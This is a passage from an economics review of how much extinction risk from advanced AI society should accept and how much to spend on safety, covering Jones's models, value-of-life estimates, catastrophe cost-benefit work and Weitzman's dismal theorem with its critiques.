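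In this example, the risk that society should accept after waiting is far below the 14 percent limit that the simplified formula gives for a choice between now and never. The formula finds the risk at which taking the gamble is no better than never taking it, so its limit is too high whenever delay would reduce the danger. The limit might be about right if delay did not reduce the danger, or if a pause by careful developers let reckless ones take the lead.

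### Which assumptions separate the results

The table's baseline is Jones's one-off choice with infinite consumption, γ = 2, v = 6, 2 percent growth without AI, and a 2 percent discount rate for future wellbeing. Each row differs from this baseline only as described.

| Change | Acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 percent |
| γ is 3 | 2.6 percent |
| A year of life is worth 3 years of consumption | 12.5 percent |
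| A year of life is worth 430 years of consumption | 0.1 percent |
| Consumption would grow by 5 percent a year without this AI | 4.1 percent |
| The discount rate for wellbeing is 0.55 percent | 3.1 percent |
| AI halves the death rate | 30 percent |
| AI halves the death rate, and the discount rate without AI is 0.55 percent | 91 percent |

The largest differences come from the value of life and from whether AI extends lives. Disagreement about γ matters less as long as γ is clearly above 1.

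The row with 5 percent growth may be the most relevant to policy. Jones compares a dangerous AI with no AI, but governments can also choose safer systems that bring part of the growth. The better the safer alternative, the less extra risk the dangerous system can justify. In Jones's first model with v = 6, a permanent 1 percent gain in consumption is worth an extinction risk of roughly 0.17 percentage points. A rule that reduced one year's growth from 10 to 8 percent would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a third of a percentage point, or two-thirds of a point with v = 3.

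## Spending estimates based on the value of life

The models in the previous section estimate how much extinction risk society should accept in return for faster growth. If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, governments still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Economists can start from the value of life that public agencies already use to decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost.

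### The price of a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is what people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, although none of the workers has agreed to certain death for that amount.

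Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons like this one, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

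In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies a $10 million value of life by a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. The result is $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. People could be willing to pay more than a year's income because they would be protecting all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the payment would be roughly 6 to 12 percent of output a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the whole risk.

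### What the Covid response reveals

Jones supports the calculation by comparing AI risk with Covid, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. US output fell by nearly 4 percent as people avoided shops, offices and social contact. If Americans in effect spent nearly 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3 percent, an AI risk at least as large might justify similar spending.

However, the 0.3 percent died despite the precautions, and it is uncertain how many deaths the precautions prevented. At today's incomes, 4 percent of output is $3,400 per person. If the precautions lowered the average person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, people gave up about $1.1 million in income for each life saved. If they lowered it by only 0.03 points, people gave up about $11 million. The 4 percent loss is therefore consistent with valuing a life at the official figure or at a tenth of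 it.

Nobody decided to spend 4 percent of national income, either. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring areas with different lockdown rules and found that customer visits to businesses fell by 60 percent, but that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Most people were protecting themselves, which is some evidence of how much they disliked the risk, but many others lost their jobs without choosing to. Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was the best amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues calculated that society would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

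Budgets for preventing pandemics are a better test of deliberate choice, and they are small. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and that a major law passed after Covid added only about $2 billion. They cite an estimate that Covid cost the country $16 trillion. If a pandemic of that size has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, reducing that chance to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. Either voters value prevention much less than the official figures imply, or governments spend less on it than voters would be willing to pay.

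### Jones's model of safety spending

In Jones's model, people can consume their income or spend part of it on reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar of spending adds as much to expected future wellbeing as it would have added to wellbeing now:

value of an extra unit of consumption = fall in risk per extra unit spent × value of future life

Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that people should spend:

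s / (1 − s) = e × δ × L

Here δ is the chance of extinction and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, e, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. American consumption is about $56,000 per person a year, so a life worth $10 million gives L = 180. With δ = 1 percent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for e, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

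The full model replaces that guess with an assumption about how risk falls as spending accumulates. If society starts with a risk of δ₀ and spends k years' worth of its output on safety, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^k]

where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and ξ is the share of that removable part that one full year of output would remove. Jones sets both at one half, so spending an entire year's output would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. He also assumes that the danger comes in 10 years, that γ is 2, and that people alive today care only about themselves.

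Under these assumptions, the recommended spending in his March 2025 draft is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
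| Initial risk is 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent | 0.78 percent |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 percent | 0.78 percent |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 percent | 0.62 percent |
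| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5 percent | 0.56 percent |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, setting the initial risk to 0.1 percent makes optimal spending zero, as does cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its value. When people also value a future population the size of today's, average optimal spending rises to 18.4 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending falls to 15 percent.

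These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, ten years of spending would cost 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's equations count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but only one year when calculating the cost, which appears to be why the percentages are too high. His introductory example avoids this problem by spreading the $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives.

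In the ten-year cases, counting every year's cost is equivalent to dividing the initial risk by ten. The best level of spending then falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is 4.9 percent of GDP a year. Jones's figure of 15.8 percent becomes the best level of spending for an initial risk of 10 percent, and his 8.3 percent becomes the best level for a risk of 5 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the exact question, but the questions also covered permanent disempowerment and were not limited to the next ten years.

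A result of zero depends on Jones's invented figures for effectiveness, so it does not show that safety spending is worthless. A break-even calculation does not need those figures. Spending 1 percent of output a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. With each life valued at $10 million, this spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk.

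### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next 100 years at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

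Shulman and Thornley propose measures including vaccine research, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7 percent, the higher of the two official American rates, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount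 rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The reduction in risk is the weakest number in the estimate because it is a judgement, with no trial or track record behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

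The AI part might cost only $10 billion, so it would have to achieve much less to be worthwhile. On the same cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Safety research could fall short of even that if it were almost useless, or if it mainly helped companies build more powerful systems sooner. But justifying the $10 billion doesn't require a precise estimate of how effective the research would be.

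A programme that spent 1 percent of American GDP would cost about $280 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. Spending has probably grown since, but nobody has experience of a programme nearly 3,000 times as large as the 2020 estimate. The first researchers hired would presumably work on the most promising problems, so results from a small programme would overstate what a very large one could achieve per dollar.

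Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to guide policy instead of longtermism, the view that ensuring a good long-run future is especially important. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, then even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify extreme sacrifices now. They expect voters to reject a policy that demands such sacrifices. Cost-benefit analysis would justify much less spending, roughly what people would pay for their own safety.

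A government that counted only the benefits to people alive today would spend little on refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, because they would save few of those people. Refuges might still save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

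They think stopping there would sacrifice little safety, because each protective measure makes the others less valuable. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Halving one chance lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but halving the other as well lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points. Their view is plausible if the cheap measures work. If those measures left most of the AI risk in place, the difference between the two policies would be much larger. In Jones's baseline, with all ten years of cost included, valuing a future population raises the spending estimate from zero to 4.9 percent of GDP.

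### Several catastrophes and one income

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government could spend too much by funding every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. Paying for a large project makes people poorer, so the next dollar they give up hurts them more.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a later date unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption now and at the later date. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would pay up to 40 percent to prevent one catastrophe while the other remained, so preventing either one seems worth the cost.

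| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing just one of the two catastrophes is best. After paying for that, people would give up 33 percent of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, but preventing it costs 35 percent.

Picking the best project and then adding others can also fail. Suppose that project A is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while projects B and C are each worth 37.5 percent and cost 20 percent. Martin and Pindyck convert these figures into utility. If w is the largest share of consumption people would pay for a project and τ is the share it costs, then at γ = 2 its benefit is 1/(1 − w) − 1 and its cost is 1/(1 − τ) − 1. The benefits of different projects add together, but the costs multiply,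 so society should choose the set with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the benefits) / (product of 1 + each cost)

| Projects | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B alone | 1.28 |
| A alone | 1.33 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

Project A is the best choice if society can have only one, but the best set leaves it out.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, using numbers they call rough. At γ = 2, society should prevent pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At γ = 4, it should add the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, and drop bioterrorism and storms. Greater risk aversion therefore favours protection against the worst losses but can reduce the number of projects worth funding. At γ = 1, society can judge each project separately, by its own costs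 and benefits.

The size of an AI programme determines whether it affects the case for other projects. Spending $10 billion over a decade would take less than 0.004 percent of American output and leave the value of other projects unchanged. Spending 15.8 percent of income every year would make each remaining dollar about 1.4 times as valuable at γ = 2, so a pandemic programme would need benefits about 40 percent larger to justify the same cost.

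The amount people would pay to prevent one threat also depends on which others remain. In the two-catastrophe example, they would pay 33 percent to prevent a catastrophe that was the only threat, but 40 percent if another remained, because the other would leave them poorer and more in need of protection. A second extinction risk reduces the amount they would pay, since people saved from one may die from the other.

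### From small personal risks to everyone's death

Catastrophes that kill people need not make the survivors poorer, so Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, translate deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They assume that a statistical life is worth seven times a person's lifetime consumption, near the middle of published estimates. If a share m of the population dies and γ is 2, the event is as bad as a permanent fall in everyone's consumption of

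1 − 1 / (1 + 7m)

At γ = 2, a pandemic that killed 5 percent of people, about as deadly as the flu of 1918–19, would be as bad as losing 26 percent of consumption. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would give up more than 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the threat of major pandemics. Part of that amount is due to the separate threat of economic disasters.

The same formula helps address a common objection to Jones's method. Economists measure the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, so it may not apply to much larger risks. At $10 million per life, the total for all Americans is about 118 years of national output, which nobody could pay. The table compares two ways of calculating the largest share of consumption people would permanently give up to avoid a given chance of death.

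| Chance of death | Multiplying the risk by the value of a life | Martin and Pindyck's formula, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 percent | 6.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 35 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 70 percent | 41 percent |
| 50 percent | 350 percent | 78 percent |
| 100 percent | 700 percent | 87.5 percent |

Simple multiplication works well for a 1 percent risk but badly for risks above about 5 percent. The objection therefore has little effect on Jones's introductory example, but it matters for anyone who multiplies $10 million by a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction. The actual error could be larger than the table shows. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues that estimated the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death at only $447,000.

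Evidence about small risks is also somewhat inconsistent. Martin and Pindyck mention a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that implied a value of life of only $3 million to $4 million. The value of life also rises more slowly with income than the usual utility function predicts. With γ = 2, Jones's function implies that someone whose income is 10 percent higher would pay over 20 percent more for safety, but studies find an increase of about 5 or 6 percent. This is another sign that estimates of γ from financial markets may not describe how people trade money against survival.

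It is also unclear whether the death of everyone is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Someone who takes a dangerous job expects their family and country to outlive them, and we cannot tell from wage data what they would pay to keep that expectation. Surveys suggest that people's answers depend on what they are thinking about. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that a few people survive. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

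### When people disagree about the probability

All these calculations use a single probability of catastrophe, but a government has to win support from people who disagree about it. *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* (Baker, Hollifield and Osambela, 2018), a Federal Reserve staff paper, models an economy in which optimists think disasters are rarer than pessimists do. The two groups trade in financial markets, and a new policy needs the consent of both. The paper defines willingness to pay as the highest tax on consumption that both groups would accept to prevent disasters.

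Disagreement about the risk of disasters lowers the amount society is willing to spend on eliminating them by as much as 40 percent, compared with a similar economy in which everyone has the same beliefs. About 17 percentage points of the reduction arise because pessimists can buy private insurance from optimists, so they need less public protection. Another 15 points arise because both groups expect to profit from betting against each other, and eliminating disasters would end the bets. The remaining 8 points arise because a political deal is harder to reach when one group cannot compensate the other.

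The two larger effects apply to AI disasters that people survive, but mostly not to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. The political problem still applies to extinction. Suppose that half the public, the optimists, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, the other half, the pessimists, put it at 10 percent, and a safety programme would cut the risk by a tenth. At $10 million per life, the programme is worth $1,000 to each optimist and $100,000 to each pessimist. If it cost everyone $5,000, the optimists would vote against it. Both groups would gain if the pessimists paid most of the bill, but a tax based on people's beliefs would encourage everyone to claim to be an optimist.

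Baker and colleagues also find that support for prevention jumps after a disaster, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk. Optimists lose money on the insurance they sold, so pessimists own a larger share of the economy and their views count for more. Governments may therefore adopt costly protection only after a disaster, which is too late if the first disaster causes extinction.

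## Extreme losses and the limits of expected utility

Economists estimate γ from losses that countries have survived, and often apply the same value to losses far larger than any on record. At γ = 4, a unit of consumption is worth about 60 times as much as usual after a 64 percent loss, the largest in Barro's data. That multiple rises to 10,000 after a 90 percent loss and 100 million after a 99 percent loss, and it grows without limit as the loss approaches 100 percent.

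With multipliers this large, an event with a tiny probability can outweigh all the disasters in the historical record. Barro's 60 disasters imply a yearly disaster probability of 1.7 percent and an average multiplier of about 7.7, which together add 0.13 to the expected value of a unit of consumption next year. A 99 percent loss would add the same amount if its yearly probability were only 1 in 760 million. Barro's 3,500 country-years contain no such loss, but by the rule of three, that excludes only yearly rates above about 1 in 1,200.

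The shape of the utility function is also uncertain in this range. Suppose people in a ruined economy can always gather food or barter for an extra amount k, equal to 1 or 5 percent of normal consumption. The multiplier then becomes ((1 + k) / (1 − b + k))^γ. The table shows the results at γ = 4.

| Share of consumption lost | Nothing extra | 1 percent extra | 5 percent extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
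| 64 percent | 60 | 56 | 43 |
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 7,100 | 2,400 |
| 99 percent | 100 million | 6.5 million | 94,000 |
| 100 percent | no limit | 104 million | 194,000 |

Data on past disasters could hardly distinguish the three columns. But for a 99 percent loss, the value in the first column is 15 times the value in the second and more than 1,000 times the value in the third.

### How limited data can make an expected value infinite

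Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result about such extreme losses that he called the dismal theorem. His model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, C, is uncertain. Weitzman asks how much present consumption people would give up for one more unit that is certain to arrive at the later date. The answer is

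β × E(C^−γ)

where β is the weight that people give to future wellbeing after allowing for time preference, and E is the average over all possible values of C.

Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and that people know its standard deviation. The average multiplier is then finite, because as C falls toward zero, the probability of such low values shrinks faster than the multiplier grows.

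In practice, people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, as investors do in Weitzman's explanation of the equity premium. The true value may be larger than their estimate, and this matters most for the chance of extreme outcomes. If the estimate is right, a fall of six standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in a billion. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the true standard deviation is three times as large, which would put the same fall only two standard deviations from the average, its overall chance rises to about 1 in 4,400.

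Weitzman averages over every possible standard deviation, giving less weight to larger ones but setting no upper limit. The result is a Student t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks only as a power of its distance from the centre. More observations raise the power and make the tails thinner.

A 90 percent loss divides consumption by 10 and a 99 percent loss divides it by 100, so the larger loss is twice as far out on a logarithmic scale. If probability in the tail falls with the tenth power of distance, the larger loss is about 1,000 times less likely, but at γ = 4 its multiplier is 10,000 times as large. Doubling the distance again, to a 99.99 percent loss, makes the outcome another 1,000 times less likely but makes the multiplier 100 million times as large. Each doubling adds more to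 the average multiplier than the one before, so the average is infinite.

More evidence postpones this result but does not prevent it. If the tail shrinks with the thirtieth power of distance, each doubling of distance makes the outcome about a billion times less likely. This outweighs the growth of the multiplier for losses up to 99.99 percent, but not for larger ones.

### What the theorem assumes and what it does not imply

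The theorem applies to many utility functions, but only if relative risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption falls to zero. People with a little extra to live on do not meet this condition, because their relative risk aversion falls toward zero as the rest of their consumption does. The theorem also assumes that the unknown standard deviation is that of the logarithm of consumption, that losses have no limit, and that people give enough weight to very large standard deviations. Weitzman accepts that stronger prior knowledge could make the answer finite, but points out that the answer would then depend on that knowledge.

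Expected future consumption is also infinite under the Student t distribution, because it makes enormous gains as likely as enormous losses. This is a good reason not to take the model as a literal description of the future.

The theorem concerns the value of the first small unit that reaches people who would otherwise have almost nothing. Further units are worth less, so the theorem does not imply that people should spend everything they have to prevent a catastrophe. Nor does it imply that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose that consumption is 1 at both dates, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will be zero at the later one. At γ = 2, the first unit saved for the later date has infinite expected value, but without discounting, the best amount to save is only about 2.9 percent of present consumption. At γ = 4, it is about 10 percent.

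In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) attributes this objection to Horowitz and Lange and to Karp. Millner finds it unconvincing because it assumes that savings are certain to reach the later date, whereas cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. If the tail stays fat enough under every policy, the expected loss is infinite whatever society does. Millner's example combines the damage formula from a standard climate model with a distribution of warming whose tail shrinks with the square of the temperature. If no policy makes that tail thinner, the expected loss is infinite whenever γ is above 1.5.

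### Nordhaus on how fat the tail must be

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. With the usual utility function and γ above 1, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20. But Nordhaus thinks societies tolerate tiny risks of total ruin when prevention is very expensive.

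He also shows that a fat tail is not enough by itself. Suppose that the chance of consumption falling below a fraction x of its normal level is proportional to x^a. The average multiplier is then finite as long as γ is below a. (This differs from Weitzman's case, in which the logarithm of consumption has the fat tail and any positive γ gives an infinite average.)

To estimate a, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. His estimate of a was 4.2 for all these falls but about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He concluded that the tail is not fat enough for the theorem to apply, because with a = 3 the average would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which he considers higher than normal.

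That threshold is too high by one, because Nordhaus put his estimate of a into a formula that requires a − 1. With a = 3, the average multiplier is infinite when γ is 3 or more. Estimates of γ from the equity premium range from about 3 to 6, so the average could easily be infinite if the estimate for the deepest falls is right. But that estimate is very imprecise. Nordhaus's periods overlap, so he counts the same collapse several times, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The data neither establish an infinite average nor rule it out.

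Nordhaus also argues that ice-core records rule out more than about 12°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on warming would not settle the matter, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. He compares two damage formulas that are almost identical for mild warming. Both put the loss of consumption at 2.5 percent for 2.5°C of warming, and at 5°C they give losses of 9 and 10 percent. At 20°C, to which he gives a 1 percent chance, the losses are 62 and 80 percent. With γ = 4, the corresponding multipliers are 49 and about 650.

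### Pindyck's limit on the multiplier

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts that the value of an extra unit of consumption should become very large as consumption approaches zero, but sees no reason for it to become infinite. He suggests it might level off at the value of a statistical life, or at a multiple of that value if a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing.

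In his example, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. At γ = 2, the average multiplier is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat tail. The table applies different limits to the same example.

| Loss at which the multiplier stops rising | Average multiplier, thin tail | Average multiplier, fat tail |
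|---|---|---|
| 83 percent | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91 percent | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 94 percent | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99 percent | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9 percent | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

The first row supports Pindyck's claim that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. His thin-tailed distribution gives a higher chance of warming by 2 or 3 degrees, which matters more than the extremes when the limit is low. Raising the limit beyond a 91 percent loss barely changes the thin-tailed average, but the fat-tailed average keeps rising. Setting a limit therefore makes the fat-tailed average finite, but doesn't settle which finite value to use.

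Millner considers the objection to the utility function the only robust criticism of the theorem. He proposes a more general class of utility functions that give finite answers even with fat tails. This class includes the functions in this section's first table that add a little extra consumption. Choosing a function from the class requires an ethical judgement as well as evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be for society.

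Asking individuals what they would pay does not settle that question. Millner shows that society's loss can be infinite even if every person's utility has a lower limit, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total even when they are a tiny part of the population. He also objects that the usual calculation uses average wellbeing and so leaves out the change in population. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a life as a gain only if its wellbeing exceeds a chosen level, and finds that this reduces the weight given to catastrophes.

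### A limit tied to the value of life

Weitzman had limited the loss himself by assuming that people die if consumption falls below a level D and that death has a utility of zero. He chose D to match λ, the rate at which people exchange consumption for a lower chance of death. The formula for D is the same as the formula for the level of consumption at which life is no better than death in Jones's model, with λ in place of v. At γ = 2 and λ = 100, D is about 1 percent of present consumption.

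Weitzman takes λ = 100 as a rough figure from studies of the value of a statistical life, measured in years of consumption. He thinks the value for civilization, or for life on Earth, would be much higher, and uses 1,000 as an example. The next table shows the largest share of consumption people would give up to remove a chance q of such a catastrophe. With γ = 2 and no discounting, this share is qλ / (1 + qλ).

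| Value of survival (λ) | Chance of 1 in 200 | Chance of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.4 percent | 0.07 percent | 0.0007 percent |
| 100 | 33 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 83 percent | 9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 98 percent | 50 percent | 1 percent |

When the probability q is 1 in 10,000, raising the value of survival λ from 100 to 10,000 increases willingness to pay from 1 percent of consumption to half. The formula depends only on the product of q and λ, so a tenfold error in the value of survival matters as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

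The first row uses Martin and Pindyck's value of life, seven times lifetime consumption, which assumes that people give up the same share of consumption for the rest of their lives. A λ of 100 assumes that they pay from a single year's consumption, so part of the gap between the first two rows comes from this difference.

The value of life also limits the multipliers at the beginning of this section. At γ = 4 and λ = 100, D is 15 percent of normal consumption, and the multiplier never exceeds about 2,000. A multiplier of 100 million would require λ above 300,000. With Jones's figure of λ = 6, consumption reaches D after a loss of about 63 percent, slightly less than the fall in output that people in Germany and Greece survived in the Second World War.

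Weitzman did not think that a limit solved the underlying problem. Enough data would make the estimate reliable for any given limit, but no finite amount of data is enough for every possible limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details of the theorem.

He also warned that computer simulations can miss the outcomes that matter most. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a 99 percent loss, which has a multiplier of 100 million, and otherwise no loss, which has a multiplier of 1. The true average multiplier is about 1,000. If analysts each run 10,000 random trials, about 90 percent of them will never see the loss and will report an average of 1. Most of the others will see it once and report about 10,000, so no analyst will get close to the true average.

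### What carries over to AI

Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement", but neither analyses these dangers. Weitzman thought the theorem mattered most where people know least about the worst outcomes. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers have good evidence about how often large ones strike. Advanced AI is much closer to his description of climate change, because nobody has observed its worst effects or established how likely they are.

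The theorem does not make the risk of extinction from AI infinitely bad, because the infinite loss comes from survivors whose consumption approaches zero, and extinction leaves no survivors. With Jones's values of γ = 2 and v = 6, extinction destroys six units of utility for each year of life lost. Without a limit on the loss, the same function makes survival on 1 percent of today's consumption 99 units a year worse than life today, or more than 16 times as bad as extinction. Weitzman's limit avoids this strange result by treating any consumption below D as equivalent to death.

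Uncertainty about the probability of extinction does not make the expected loss infinite either. Expected utility uses the average probability, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so the expected loss is finite if the value of survival is finite. Leigh notes in his Australian Treasury lecture that Jones's case for spending heavily on AI safety points in the same direction as the dismal theorem but does not rely on it.

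The value of survival, λ, depends heavily on how much future generations count. Suppose λ is 100 for people who expect to live for another 40 years. If they instead value a future worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing, λ rises to 2,500, and the amount they would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction rises from 1 percent to 20 percent of a year's consumption. If they do not discount the future and expect humanity to last forever, the value of survival is infinite, and so is the expected loss from any chance of extinction.

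Treating death as the worst possible outcome is also an assumption. Some people might consider permanent subjugation by AI systems worse than extinction, and economists cannot infer how much worse from wages or asset prices.

A useful check for AI disasters that people survive comes from Nordhaus, who asks whether the best building code keeps changing as engineers take rarer and larger earthquakes into account. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1 percent chance of destroying half of consumption, a 0.1 percent chance of destroying 90 percent and a 0.01 percent chance of destroying 99 percent. At γ = 4, these outcomes add 0.16, 10 and 10,000 to the expected value of a unit of consumption, so the total depends almost entirely on the least likely one. If the multiplier cannot exceed 2,000, they add 0.16, 2 and 0.2. The rarest outcome then matters much less, but more than 90 percent of the total still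 comes from losses larger than any in Barro's data.

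## Precautionary rules when probabilities are unknown

A cost-benefit calculation needs a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. House fires are a risk in this sense. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, the yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and insurers can check that figure against long records. An AI catastrophe is what economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

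*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI presents an even harder problem. Knight assumed that people could at least list the possible events. With AI, analysts may not have imagined some of the worst ones, a situation that the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty.

### What an average leaves out

A common response is to average experts' estimates. Suppose half the experts think each deployment of a new kind of AI system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the other half think the chance is 10 percent. The average is 5.05 percent. Someone who maximizes expected utility and trusts both groups equally would treat the next deployment as if everyone agreed on 5.05 percent.

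But the average doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. If ten deployments passed without a disaster, the optimists would look more credible, and the average would fall to 2.7 percent. If the 5.05 percent had come from a long accident record, ten more deployments would barely change it. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is only 1 percent. The experts' answers don't show which average is right or whether both groups deserve equal trust.

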